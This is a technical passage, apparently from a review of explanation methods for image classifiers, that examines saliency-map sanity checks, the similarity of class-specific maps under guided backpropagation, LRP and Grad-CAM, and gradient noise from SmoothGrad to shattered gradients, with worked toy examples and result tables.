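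They measured the similarity between the maps from before and after in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels from least to most important, one using absolute values and the other keeping the signs. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth was the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of edges.

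| Method | How it makes a map | When the weights were randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score at each pixel | Map changed |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies of the image | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional feature maps, weighted by their gradients | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Signs changed, outline remained |
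| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from a blank image, times pixel value | Signs changed, outline remained |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without negative signals at the ReLUs | Map hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation times Grad-CAM | Map hardly changed |

Guided backpropagation's result held for every network and dataset they tried. In a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable whether the network was trained or had all its weights random. Nie and colleagues had found that training made somewhat more difference in VGG-16, where the untrained network's picture kept background that the trained network's left out.

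The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depend on the measure. A bird was still visible in their maps after many stages of randomisation, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explained this by showing that an image multiplied by random numbers remains visible.

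In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. A person could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

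Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to edge detectors, which outline objects without a trained network. They showed that an untrained network can also produce edges. If it applies a single random 3×3 filter, then a ReLU, and sums the outputs, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. In a uniform area, these units tend to be all on or all off, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation give the same map here, because every signal coming back to the ReLU is positive.

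Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the weight test to more methods, using 200 photographs for each network. The maps from DeconvNet and RectGrad, like those from guided backpropagation, were independent of the later layers. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) had introduced RectGrad as an improvement in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*. It lets a signal through a ReLU only if the signal times the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at zero, this is essentially guided backpropagation. A higher threshold takes RectGrad outside the assumptions of Nie and colleagues' proof, as Kim and colleagues had argued, but in Sixt and colleagues' tests the maps still didn't depend on the later layers.

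### Objections to the test

Before *Sanity Checks* came out, the same group published a shorter version of the weight test as *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), and Sundararajan and Taly disputed it in *A Note about* (2018). Integrated gradients fails the test if the signs are dropped before the maps are compared, and passes if they are kept. *Sanity Checks* then reported the correlation with and without signs. Guided backpropagation fails either way, because its maps stay similar.

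Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could make a method fail a sanity check. A handwritten digit, for example, is the only thing in its picture, so a method that highlights the digit for both a trained and an untrained network may still be working correctly for the trained one. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would not look like a copy of the image. In one, each image contained two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but both objects for an untrained network.

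This shows that guided backpropagation maps can depend on training. The result fits Nie and colleagues' account, since a network whose task doesn't require the baboon can learn convolutional filters that don't respond to it. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and they didn't make maps for two different classes in the same image, the test on which guided backpropagation had done worst.

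Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected that the test rewards noise. One factor in the formula for the SSIM of two maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of about zero, which makes the whole expression small. A method that outputs random noise would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration confirms this, as the similarity between gradient maps and pure noise was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests a related problem, that randomising the weights may itself make the gradients noisier.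 So the gradient's pass is weak evidence in its favour.

Binder and colleagues also argued that maps should stay partly the same when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either. In ResNet-34, a network in which signals can skip layers, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated, so a good map shouldn't change much. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) adds that some layers of an oversized network may contribute little to its output. These arguments explain some similarity after partial randomisation, but not why the guided backpropagation maps of the bone X-rays looked the same when every weight was random.

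Binder and colleagues blurred parts of photographs in order of their importance in each map. Guided backpropagation predicted the effect of the blurring on the network's output substantially better than the gradient did. A map that copies only part of the image might do well on this test without any information about the class, if it leaves out the background and the network relies on the object.

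### Re-examination in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run the weight test, though with more caution. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes the test and later revisions of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the gradient as passing both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests and guided backpropagation as failing both, but notes that the outcome depends on the implementation, architecture and dataset. Studies also differ in what they mean by "fully random". Adebayo and colleagues also reset the values that Inception v3 uses to normalise its signals, whereas *Playing the network backward* (2026), which repeats the test on two newer networks, leaves the corresponding values as they were after training.

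*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a supplementary check, citing Binder and colleagues' criticisms. When the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, the plain gradient's similarity scores were between 0.19 and 0.42. SplitLRP, another method it examines, scored about 0.99 on HOG and 1.00 on rank correlation, so its maps barely depended on those layers.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, generalised the theory behind such results. They proved that the backward pass through a random network with one hidden layer approximately recovers the input under a family of altered rules, including guided backpropagation and RectGrad. The weights needn't be Gaussian, as long as every direction is equally likely. These rules all discard parts of the backward signal that conflict with the layer's activations.

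Zheng and colleagues interpret the maps as showing which information from the image the network uses, not how much each pixel contributes to a score. If they are right, a guided backpropagation map of a cat on a carpet could show that the network responds to the whiskers and not to the carpet, but not whether the whiskers raise the score for "tabby" more than for "Persian cat".

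## Why maps for different classes come out alike

Guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture for every class because it mostly copies parts of the photograph. The plain gradient is a true derivative of the class score and does not copy the photograph, but its maps for two classes can also look alike. The two small networks from the earlier sections show how this happens.

### What the classes share

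In the four-pixel network, class $a$ depends mainly on the first hidden unit ($S_a = 2h_1 + h_2$) and class $b$ on the second ($S_b = h_1 + 3h_2$). For the example pixels the second unit is off, so its ReLU blocks the gradient through that unit for both classes, and the input gradients are (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). Display programs usually rescale each map so that its largest value is white, which makes these two maps look identical. The largest weight in the last layer, the 3 that connects class $b$ to the second unit, has no effect on either map.

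In any ReLU network, the classes share every step of the backward pass except the first, which uses the last layer's weights $w_c$ for class $c$. If $J^{\top}$ is the product of all the shared steps, the gradients of classes $a$ and $b$ differ by $J^{\top}(w_a - w_b)$. The gradients are similar if $J^{\top}$ removes or shrinks most of $w_a - w_b$.

Saliency maps for different classes can look alike because they discard the signs of the gradients. In the five-pixel strip, the two gradients are (1, −1, 0, −2, 2) and (−3, 3, 0, 1, −1). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.71, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. The saliency maps keep only the absolute values, (1, 1, 0, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 0, 1, 1), and the cosine between these is +0.71. Even if two gradients were unrelated noise with normally distributed entries, their absolute values would have a cosine of about 0.64.

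### Swapping the chosen unit

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tested how much a map depends on the unit chosen. They treated the backward pass as a network with two inputs. The first is a vector with a 1 for the chosen unit and a 0 for every other unit. The second is the set of ReLU masks and pooling switches from the forward pass.

They built eight versions of this backward network. At a max-pooling layer, each version either followed the switches or put each value in the centre of its window. At a ReLU, it applied the mask, set negative signals to zero, did both, or did neither. With switches, applying the mask alone gives the plain gradient, zeroing negative signals alone gives DeconvNet, and doing both gives a method much like guided backpropagation. On a photograph of a trilobite, the four versions that zeroed negative signals recovered its edges,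 and the other four did not. Using the switches made the pictures only slightly clearer.

The main test ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house and kept the resulting masks and switches fixed. It compared pictures made for three targets in a layer: the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The test covered the plain gradient, DeconvNet and the guided version, each at the last pooling layer and at the class scores. The pictures barely changed across the three targets, and those made from the class scores changed least.

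Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the masks and switches to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. If one randomises the strength of every wave but keeps its phase, which sets where its crests fall, the edges in the image remain recognisable. Masks and switches similarly record where units responded but not how strongly. To measure how much they reveal about an image, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's output plus the masks, the switches or both. Compared with using the masks alone, the reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches and 46% lower with both.

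Simonyan and colleagues found that the brightest pixels of a gradient map fall on the object often enough to draw a box around it. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain this by saying that the map marks whatever foreground object the network has detected, regardless of the class for which the map is computed. They checked this on 4,276 photographs from 445 categories, only 215 of which the network had learned. They used the gradient map for the highest-scoring class as a starting point for GrabCut, a segmentation program. For AlexNet, the average overlap with the true outline was 57.1%, about the same as the 57.3% of a system trained with bounding boxes. Starting GrabCut from a fixed blob in the middle of the photograph gave 46.3%, and using DeconvNet gave only 48.3%.

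The 2013 localisation test lacked a comparison with the fixed blob. This comparison shows that gradient maps do help to find objects, but they helped even though about half of the categories had no class score of their own. Each photograph in the 2013 test had one main object to find, so a map of the foreground would have done well without depending on the class.

### Measuring the difference between two maps

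Mahendran and Vedaldi compared their pictures by eye. Later researchers measured the differences and found that the plain gradient changes more between classes than the altered rules do, as Nie and colleagues had reported for VGG-16. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) computed maps for the same two classes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-19. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class and a random class using SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation tests. Several altered rules scored very close to 1, and the remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

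These numbers are compatible with what Mahendran and Vedaldi saw. A gradient map is grainy, and its grain can change completely while the bright area stays on the same object, so a large distance doesn't mean that the map has moved to the evidence for the other class. Distance can also mislead in another way. Deng and colleagues found that deep Taylor decomposition, an altered backward rule, had a fairly large average distance even though its maps for two classes were often identical. The distance came from photographs where one class had a negative score, because the method returns a map of zeros for that class.

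In *There and Back Again* (2020), Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues made a comparison with a clearer expected result. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, they made one map for the class VGG-16 scored highest and another for the class it scored lowest. The lowest-scoring class is almost never in the picture, so its map should be uninformative, and the rank correlation between the two maps should be close to zero. They computed maps at several layers as well as at the pixels. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer. When they summed the signed gradient over the channels, instead of taking the largest absolute value, the correlation was negative. In the trained network, evidence for one class counts against the other, as in the five-pixel strip.

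Nearly every method becomes more sensitive to class if the network is first trained for one small step on the photograph, with the class in question as its label, before the gradient is computed. For the least likely class, this step disrupts the map and makes it look more random. The procedure requires one extra forward and backward pass.

### Chains of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues proved that the influence of the class must fade on the way back through the layers for one family of altered rules. An example is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score over the pixels. At every layer, each unit divides its share among only the inputs that contribute positively, in proportion to their contributions, so the matrix for this step has no negative entries.

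Suppose that each layer's matrix is

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that one class starts from (1, 0) and the other from (0, 1), which are at right angles. The signals for the two classes are then the columns of the powers of $N$.

| Layers passed | Signal for the first class | Signal for the second class | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
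| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

With no negative entries, each multiplication can only blend the existing columns. The new columns lie between the old ones, and the angle between them shrinks. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one,

$$N_1 N_2 N_3 \cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^{\top}$$

provided that the matrices settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Multiplying this by any starting signal $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^{\top}v)$, which is always the same list $c$ times a single number. The class affects only that number, and rescaling the map for display removes it.

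The theorem covers this version of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, which all use the same rule. On VGG-16, the LRP maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by less than 0.0004 in total after each was scaled to run from 0 to 1. The evidence is experimental for versions of LRP that include some negative contributions and for PatternAttribution, a related method. Sixt and colleagues sent two random signals back from the last layer and measured the cosine between them at each layer. The cosine rose to at least 0.99 for most of the altered rules. DeepLIFT was the only altered rule whose maps stayed sensitive to the last layers. It compares a photograph with a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other.

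The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, DeconvNet or RectGrad. They set parts of the backward signal to zero depending on the signal itself, so their steps are not multiplications by a fixed matrix. Nie and colleagues' analysis explains the behaviour of these methods instead.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient either, because a network's weights have both signs. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has columns at right angles, and so does each of its powers. But maps for different classes can still look alike when some weights are negative. If the two off-diagonal entries of $N$ are −1 instead of 1, the signals after three layers are (14, −13) and (−13, 14). These are almost exactly opposite, so a map of absolute values would look nearly the same for both. The trained weights therefore determine whether a plain gradient map keeps its dependence on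 the class.

### Stopping at the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM avoids most of the backward pass by stopping at the last convolutional layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted the map for each class to mark the matching animal in a photograph of a cat and a dog. They chose the last convolutional layer because its units respond to features such as object parts and still have positions in the image, while the fully connected layers discard this spatial information.

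Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer and $A^k_{ij}$ its value at row $i$ and column $j$. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions in the feature map, which gives each feature map one weight for the class:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

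$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two positions, with a cat on the left and a dog on the right. One feature map responds to whiskers and has the values (3, 0), and another responds to muzzles and has the values (0, 3). If the weights for "cat" are 2 and −1, the weighted sum is (6, −3), and the ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the map is (6, 0). With the weights −1 and 2 for "dog", the map is (0, 6). Selvaraju and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes marked more than the class in question.

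The Grad-CAM map is coarse. For VGG-16 it has 14 by 14 values, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels. It can show where the cat is, but not that the stripes led the network to classify it as a "tiger cat". To restore the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the photograph and multiplied it by the guided backpropagation picture, calling the result Guided Grad-CAM. The result varies with the class almost entirely because of the coarse map.

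The Grad-CAM paper tested class discrimination on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Guided Grad-CAM outperformed both guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, but it is the product of the coarse Grad-CAM map and guided backpropagation, so the result doesn't show how well the coarse map performs alone. The paper also repeated the ImageNet localisation test with a single VGG-16, so that every method used the same labels. With five guesses per photograph, boxes from Grad-CAM had an error of 46.4%, against 51.5% for those from the plain gradient.

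Grad-CAM works only near the end of the network. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of each layer and found that accuracy generally rose with depth, so features closer to the input distinguish the classes less well. In an early layer, a feature map may respond to fur on both the cat and the dog. Grad-CAM gives that feature map a single weight for the whole image, so the saliency map for either class can only show both animals or neither. A method that doesn't average the gradient over positions can still use its differences from place to place.

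Rebuffi and colleagues saw the effect in the Pointing Game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map falls on an object of the requested class. With ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC photographs, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at the last convolutional layer. At most earlier layers it scored below 69.6%, the score from always choosing the centre of the image.

The harder photographs in this test are more informative about class sensitivity, because they contain at least one other class and the requested objects cover less than a quarter of the image. On these, pointing at the centre scored 42.4%, Grad-CAM 82.3% and the plain gradient 70.3%, so the gradient does carry information about where a particular class is. But each method was scored at its best layer, which for the gradient was inside the network rather than at the pixels.

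### Adding the same function to every score

A class score can also contain a part that has nothing to do with choosing between classes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that one can add any function $g(x)$ of the image to all the class scores at once:

$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla_x \tilde S_c = \nabla_x S_c + \nabla_x g$$

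Adding the same function $g(x)$ of the input to every class score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The training loss therefore stays the same too. But the gradient of every score changes by $\nabla_x g$, which can be anything.

Adding $g(x) = 10x_4$ to both class scores in the four-pixel network raises them from 1 and 0.5 to 7 and 6.5 but doesn't change the probabilities. The gradients of the scores become (2, 2, 0, 10) and (1, 1, 0, 10). Both maps are now brightest at the fourth pixel, although a small change to that pixel doesn't affect the probability of either class. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports an alteration of this kind to a VGG-19 network. It badly distorted the maps computed from the class scores but didn't change those computed from the softmax probabilities.

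Nobody adds such a function in ordinary training, so Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. They suggested that a class score also roughly measures how typical the image is of real images of that class, so its gradient shows how to make the image more typical. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a penalty that pushed the scores towards measuring typicality. The gradient maps became more structured and did better on tests of explanatory power. Pushing the scores the other way made the maps worse. The penalty lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

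Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula separates the two parts of a score:

$$S_c = \log P_c + \log\sum_k e^{S_k}$$

The second term is the same for all classes, and its gradient is the average of all the score gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. If this gradient is large compared with the gradient of $\log P_c$, the maps for different classes will look alike.

This shared term comes mostly from the few classes that the network considers likely. If the gradients of all 1,000 classes had a large part in common, subtracting the average gradient of the other classes from one class's gradient would change its map noticeably. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) made this subtraction in Grad-CAM and found that the maps matched the ordinary ones. One reason to expect this is that plain gradient descent adds nothing to the last layer's weights that all classes share.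 The derivative of the loss with respect to a class score is $P_k - 1$ for the correct class and $P_k$ for the others. These derivatives add up to zero, so the updates to those weights cancel when summed over the classes.

### Differentiating a contrast

If one wants to know why a network chose one class over another, it makes sense to differentiate the difference between them. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, subtracted from each class's gradient a weighted average of the gradients of all its rivals:

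$$\nabla_x S_c - \sum_{s\neq c}\alpha_s \nabla_x S_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k\neq c}e^{S_k}}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1, so a function added to every score cancels out. The most likely rival has the largest weight. Wang and Wang showed that this contrast is, up to a positive factor, the gradient of the softmax probability:

$$\nabla_x P_c = P_c(1-P_c)\Big(\nabla_x S_c - \sum_{s\neq c}\alpha_s\nabla_x S_s\Big)$$

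One can therefore compute it with a single backward pass that starts after the softmax.

The signs in a contrast are needed to tell the two classes apart. For the two-class, five-pixel strip, the contrast for class A is the gradient of A's score minus that of B's, (4, −4, 0, −3, 3), and the contrast for class B is the exact negative. Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, would make the two contrast maps identical, and so more alike than the maps of the two scores. The same happens approximately in a larger network when two classes share nearly all the probability.

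Wang and Wang applied the contrast mainly to Grad-CAM and similar methods, leaving out the final ReLU so that negative regions stayed visible. In one example, a network gave a photograph of a seabird a probability of 0.73 for "northern fulmar" and 0.22 for "black-footed albatross". Blurring the regions that counted against "albatross" should raise its probability. Blurring the negative regions from ordinary Grad-CAM instead lowered it to 0.01, because they included parts of the bird that both classes depended on. Blurring the negative regions from the contrastive version raised it to 0.84.

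*Why Not Other Classes?* repeated the experiment on five collections of images whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as bird species and car models. It used only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) reran part of this work with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. The table gives the second class's share for bird photographs when everything outside the chosen regions was blurred.

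| Regions left sharp | Study | Share before | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Wang and Wang | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Positive | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Negative | Wang and Wang | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Negative | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Keeping only the negative regions should lower the share. With ordinary Grad-CAM, the share rose in both studies, so those regions did not count against the second class relative to the first. The contrast moved the share in the right direction every time.

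Wang and Wang tested input gradients on nine networks by shifting the pixels of ImageNet photographs very slightly in the direction of each gradient's sign. Following the contrast raised the correct class's probability and the network's accuracy the most. Following the plain score gradient raised the score but did not reliably raise the probability. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the pattern after correcting an error in the published formula and learning from Wang and Wang that the shifts had been three times as large as stated.

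As Eriksson and colleagues remarked, these results are unsurprising. Both tests measure changes in probability, so a method that differentiates the probability ought to do better on them than one that differentiates the score. They found that the contrast makes little difference when one class dominates. On bird photographs whose second most likely class had a probability below 0.1, leaving only the positive regions sharp gave the top class a share of 0.98 with either method. Their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, probably because of an undocumented difference in how the two groups drew them. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, most Grad-CAM maps made no sense with or without the contrast. A method designed for transformers worked better, and the contrast added some detail to its maps.

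### The class-sensitivity tests in CASE

Selvaraju and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM can separate a cat from a dog standing beside it. Separating two candidate labels for a single object is harder. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) made maps for the two most likely classes of each photograph and measured what share of their brightest 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. They tested Grad-CAM, four of its variants and their own method, CASE, on ImageNet photographs that each network had classified correctly.

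| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The threshold is lenient, since two unrelated maps would share only about 5% of their brightest pixels. However, a high overlap isn't necessarily a fault. If the two most likely labels are terrier breeds and the photograph shows one dog, the evidence for both may be in the same place.

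All the methods passed on DenseNet when applied to its last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active on average for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. When Williamson and colleagues instead used the normalisation layer that follows it, where nearly all channels are active, only Score-CAM and CASE passed. They concluded that a few selective channels separate the classes better than many shared ones.

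CASE starts from the gradient of the class score at the chosen layer. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the class in question and averages their gradients. If $\gamma$ is the gradient for the class and $\bar\gamma$ is this average, CASE keeps only the part of $\gamma$ at right angles to $\bar\gamma$:

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle\gamma,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

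The second most likely class will often be among the three, so CASE removes much of what the two maps would have shared. It therefore succeeds on the overlap test partly because of how it is defined.

Williamson and colleagues therefore also masked the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. On DenseNet and ResNet, CASE did about as well as the other methods. On VGG, masking the pixels chosen by CASE lowered confidence by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM, both of which had failed the overlap test on that network. Williamson and colleagues' explanation is that a network's confidence can depend more on features that several classes share than on features that tell those classes apart.

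## Why the maps are noisy and grow noisier with depth

In the gradient map of a photograph, the brightest pixels tend to cluster on the object, but a bright pixel often has dark neighbours, and other bright pixels are scattered over empty background. Researchers call both effects noise. "Depth" here can mean either the total number of layers in a network or the number of layers the backward pass has gone through on its way to the pixels.

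A vanishing gradient can't explain the noise by itself. A derivative that passes back through many layers is a product of many factors, and if most of these are below one, it shrinks towards zero. But rescaling a map for display cancels any uniform shrinkage, so noise appears only if the entries change relative to one another. For example, if the gradient of the four-pixel network shrinks from (2, 2, 0, 0) to (0.002, 0.002, 0, 0), the displayed map stays the same.

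### Kinks in the class score

The class score of a ReLU network changes continuously as the image changes, but its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In the four-pixel network, the second hidden unit, which receives $x_3 - x_4$, is off for the pixels (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6). Raising $x_3$ from 0.2 to 0.7 switches it on. The score for class $a$ rises only from 1 to 1.1, but its gradient jumps from (2, 2, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 1, −1). The jump happens when $x_3$ passes 0.6, so images with $x_3$ at 0.59 and 0.61 have different maps even though they look the same.

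In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) looked for such fluctuations in Inception v3. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with random noise too slight for people to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to a single pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely, even when divided by the largest entry in the gradient.

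They concluded that an average of the gradient over nearby images is more meaningful than the gradient at one exact image. SmoothGrad estimates this average by adding random noise to the image $n$ times and averaging the resulting gradients:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c(x)$ is the gradient of the score for class $c$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. In the four-pixel network with $\sigma = 0.2$, the second unit switches on in about 8% of the noisy copies and the first switches off in about 4%. The average gradient for class $a$ is therefore about (1.92, 1.92, 0.08, −0.08). As $x_3$ goes from 0.59 to 0.61, the third entry of the average rises from 0.49 to 0.51 instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

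Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, though the ideal level varied from image to image. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They also capped the values in each map at about the 99th percentile, because a few pixels often have far larger derivatives than the rest, and scaling the map to fit them can turn it almost entirely black.

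In a random sample of 200 photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient or integrated gradients maps, especially for objects on a uniform background. Adding noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner, and using noise both in training and in making the maps gave the cleanest results. They made all these comparisons by eye. They called their explanation a conjecture and pointed out that the noise might instead work by affecting some textures more than others.

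Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, disputed that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. They expanded the average as a Taylor series and found that it consists of the original gradient plus terms that contain higher derivatives of the score, multiplied by powers of $\sigma$. None of these looked to them like a smoothing term. But blurring any smooth function with Gaussian noise gives just such a series, which begins

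$$\mathbb{E}\big[M_c(x+\varepsilon)\big] = M_c(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla^2 M_c(x) + \dots$$

The second term is negative at a peak of $M_c$ and positive in a dip, so it flattens both. The terms with higher derivatives are smoothing written as a series. The series requires a score with many derivatives, so Seo and colleagues had to treat the network as if it were a smooth approximation. In a true ReLU network the gradient is constant between jumps, so every higher derivative there is zero. For the four-pixel network, the series would predict that noise has no effect.

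### Shattered gradients

A deeper network can divide the space of images into many more regions, and its gradient can jump at every boundary between them. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this effect in untrained networks in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. Their simplest networks mapped one number to another through hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the derivative at one input did not help predict the derivative at the next. They called this loss of similarity shattering.

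They explained it by counting paths. A path runs through one unit in each layer, and it is active if all its units are on. Each active path contributes the product of its weights, and the gradient is the sum of these products. If the weights are random, independent and zero on average, the products for different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs can then resemble each other only through paths that are active for both.

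A network with $N$ units in each of $L$ layers has $N^L$ paths. Suppose that each input switches on half the units in every layer, and that a quarter are on for both inputs, as one would expect if coin tosses decided which units were on. Each input then has $(N/2)^L$ active paths and shares $(N/4)^L$ of them with the other, so the correlation between the two gradients is

$$\frac{(N/4)^L}{(N/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

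A network with four units in each of three layers has 64 paths. Each of the two inputs activates eight of them, and one path is active for both, so the correlation is 1/8.

Residual networks, or resnets, add each layer's input to its output, which creates a path that skips the layer and is active for every input. In the simplest version, the skip adds 1 to both the variance of the gradient and the covariance between the two gradients. The route through the ReLUs adds 1 to the variance but only 1/2 to the covariance. Each layer therefore multiplies the correlation by 1.5/2, or 3/4, and after $L$ layers it is $(3/4)^L$.

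The loss is much slower in residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread. The sum of all the earlier layers' outputs grows with depth, but normalisation keeps each new contribution the same size. Later layers therefore change the total less and less, and the correlation falls only as

$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{L}}$$

where $\beta$ is a factor by which the network's designer can shrink the ReLU route further.

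| Layers | Plain | Simple residual | Residual with batch normalisation, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14 |

The formula is rough when $\beta$ is small. For 100 layers and $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 1, whereas the exact calculation gives 0.7.

The proofs are for fully connected networks, so Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The similarities between the gradients for different photographs quickly disappeared with depth in the plain networks, but were still visible at 50 layers in the residual networks, with $\beta = 0.1$.

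All of this applies to networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The coin-toss assumption also held, on average, only with batch normalisation. Without it, units in the deep layers tended to be either on for every input or off for every input, which makes gradients at different inputs more alike.

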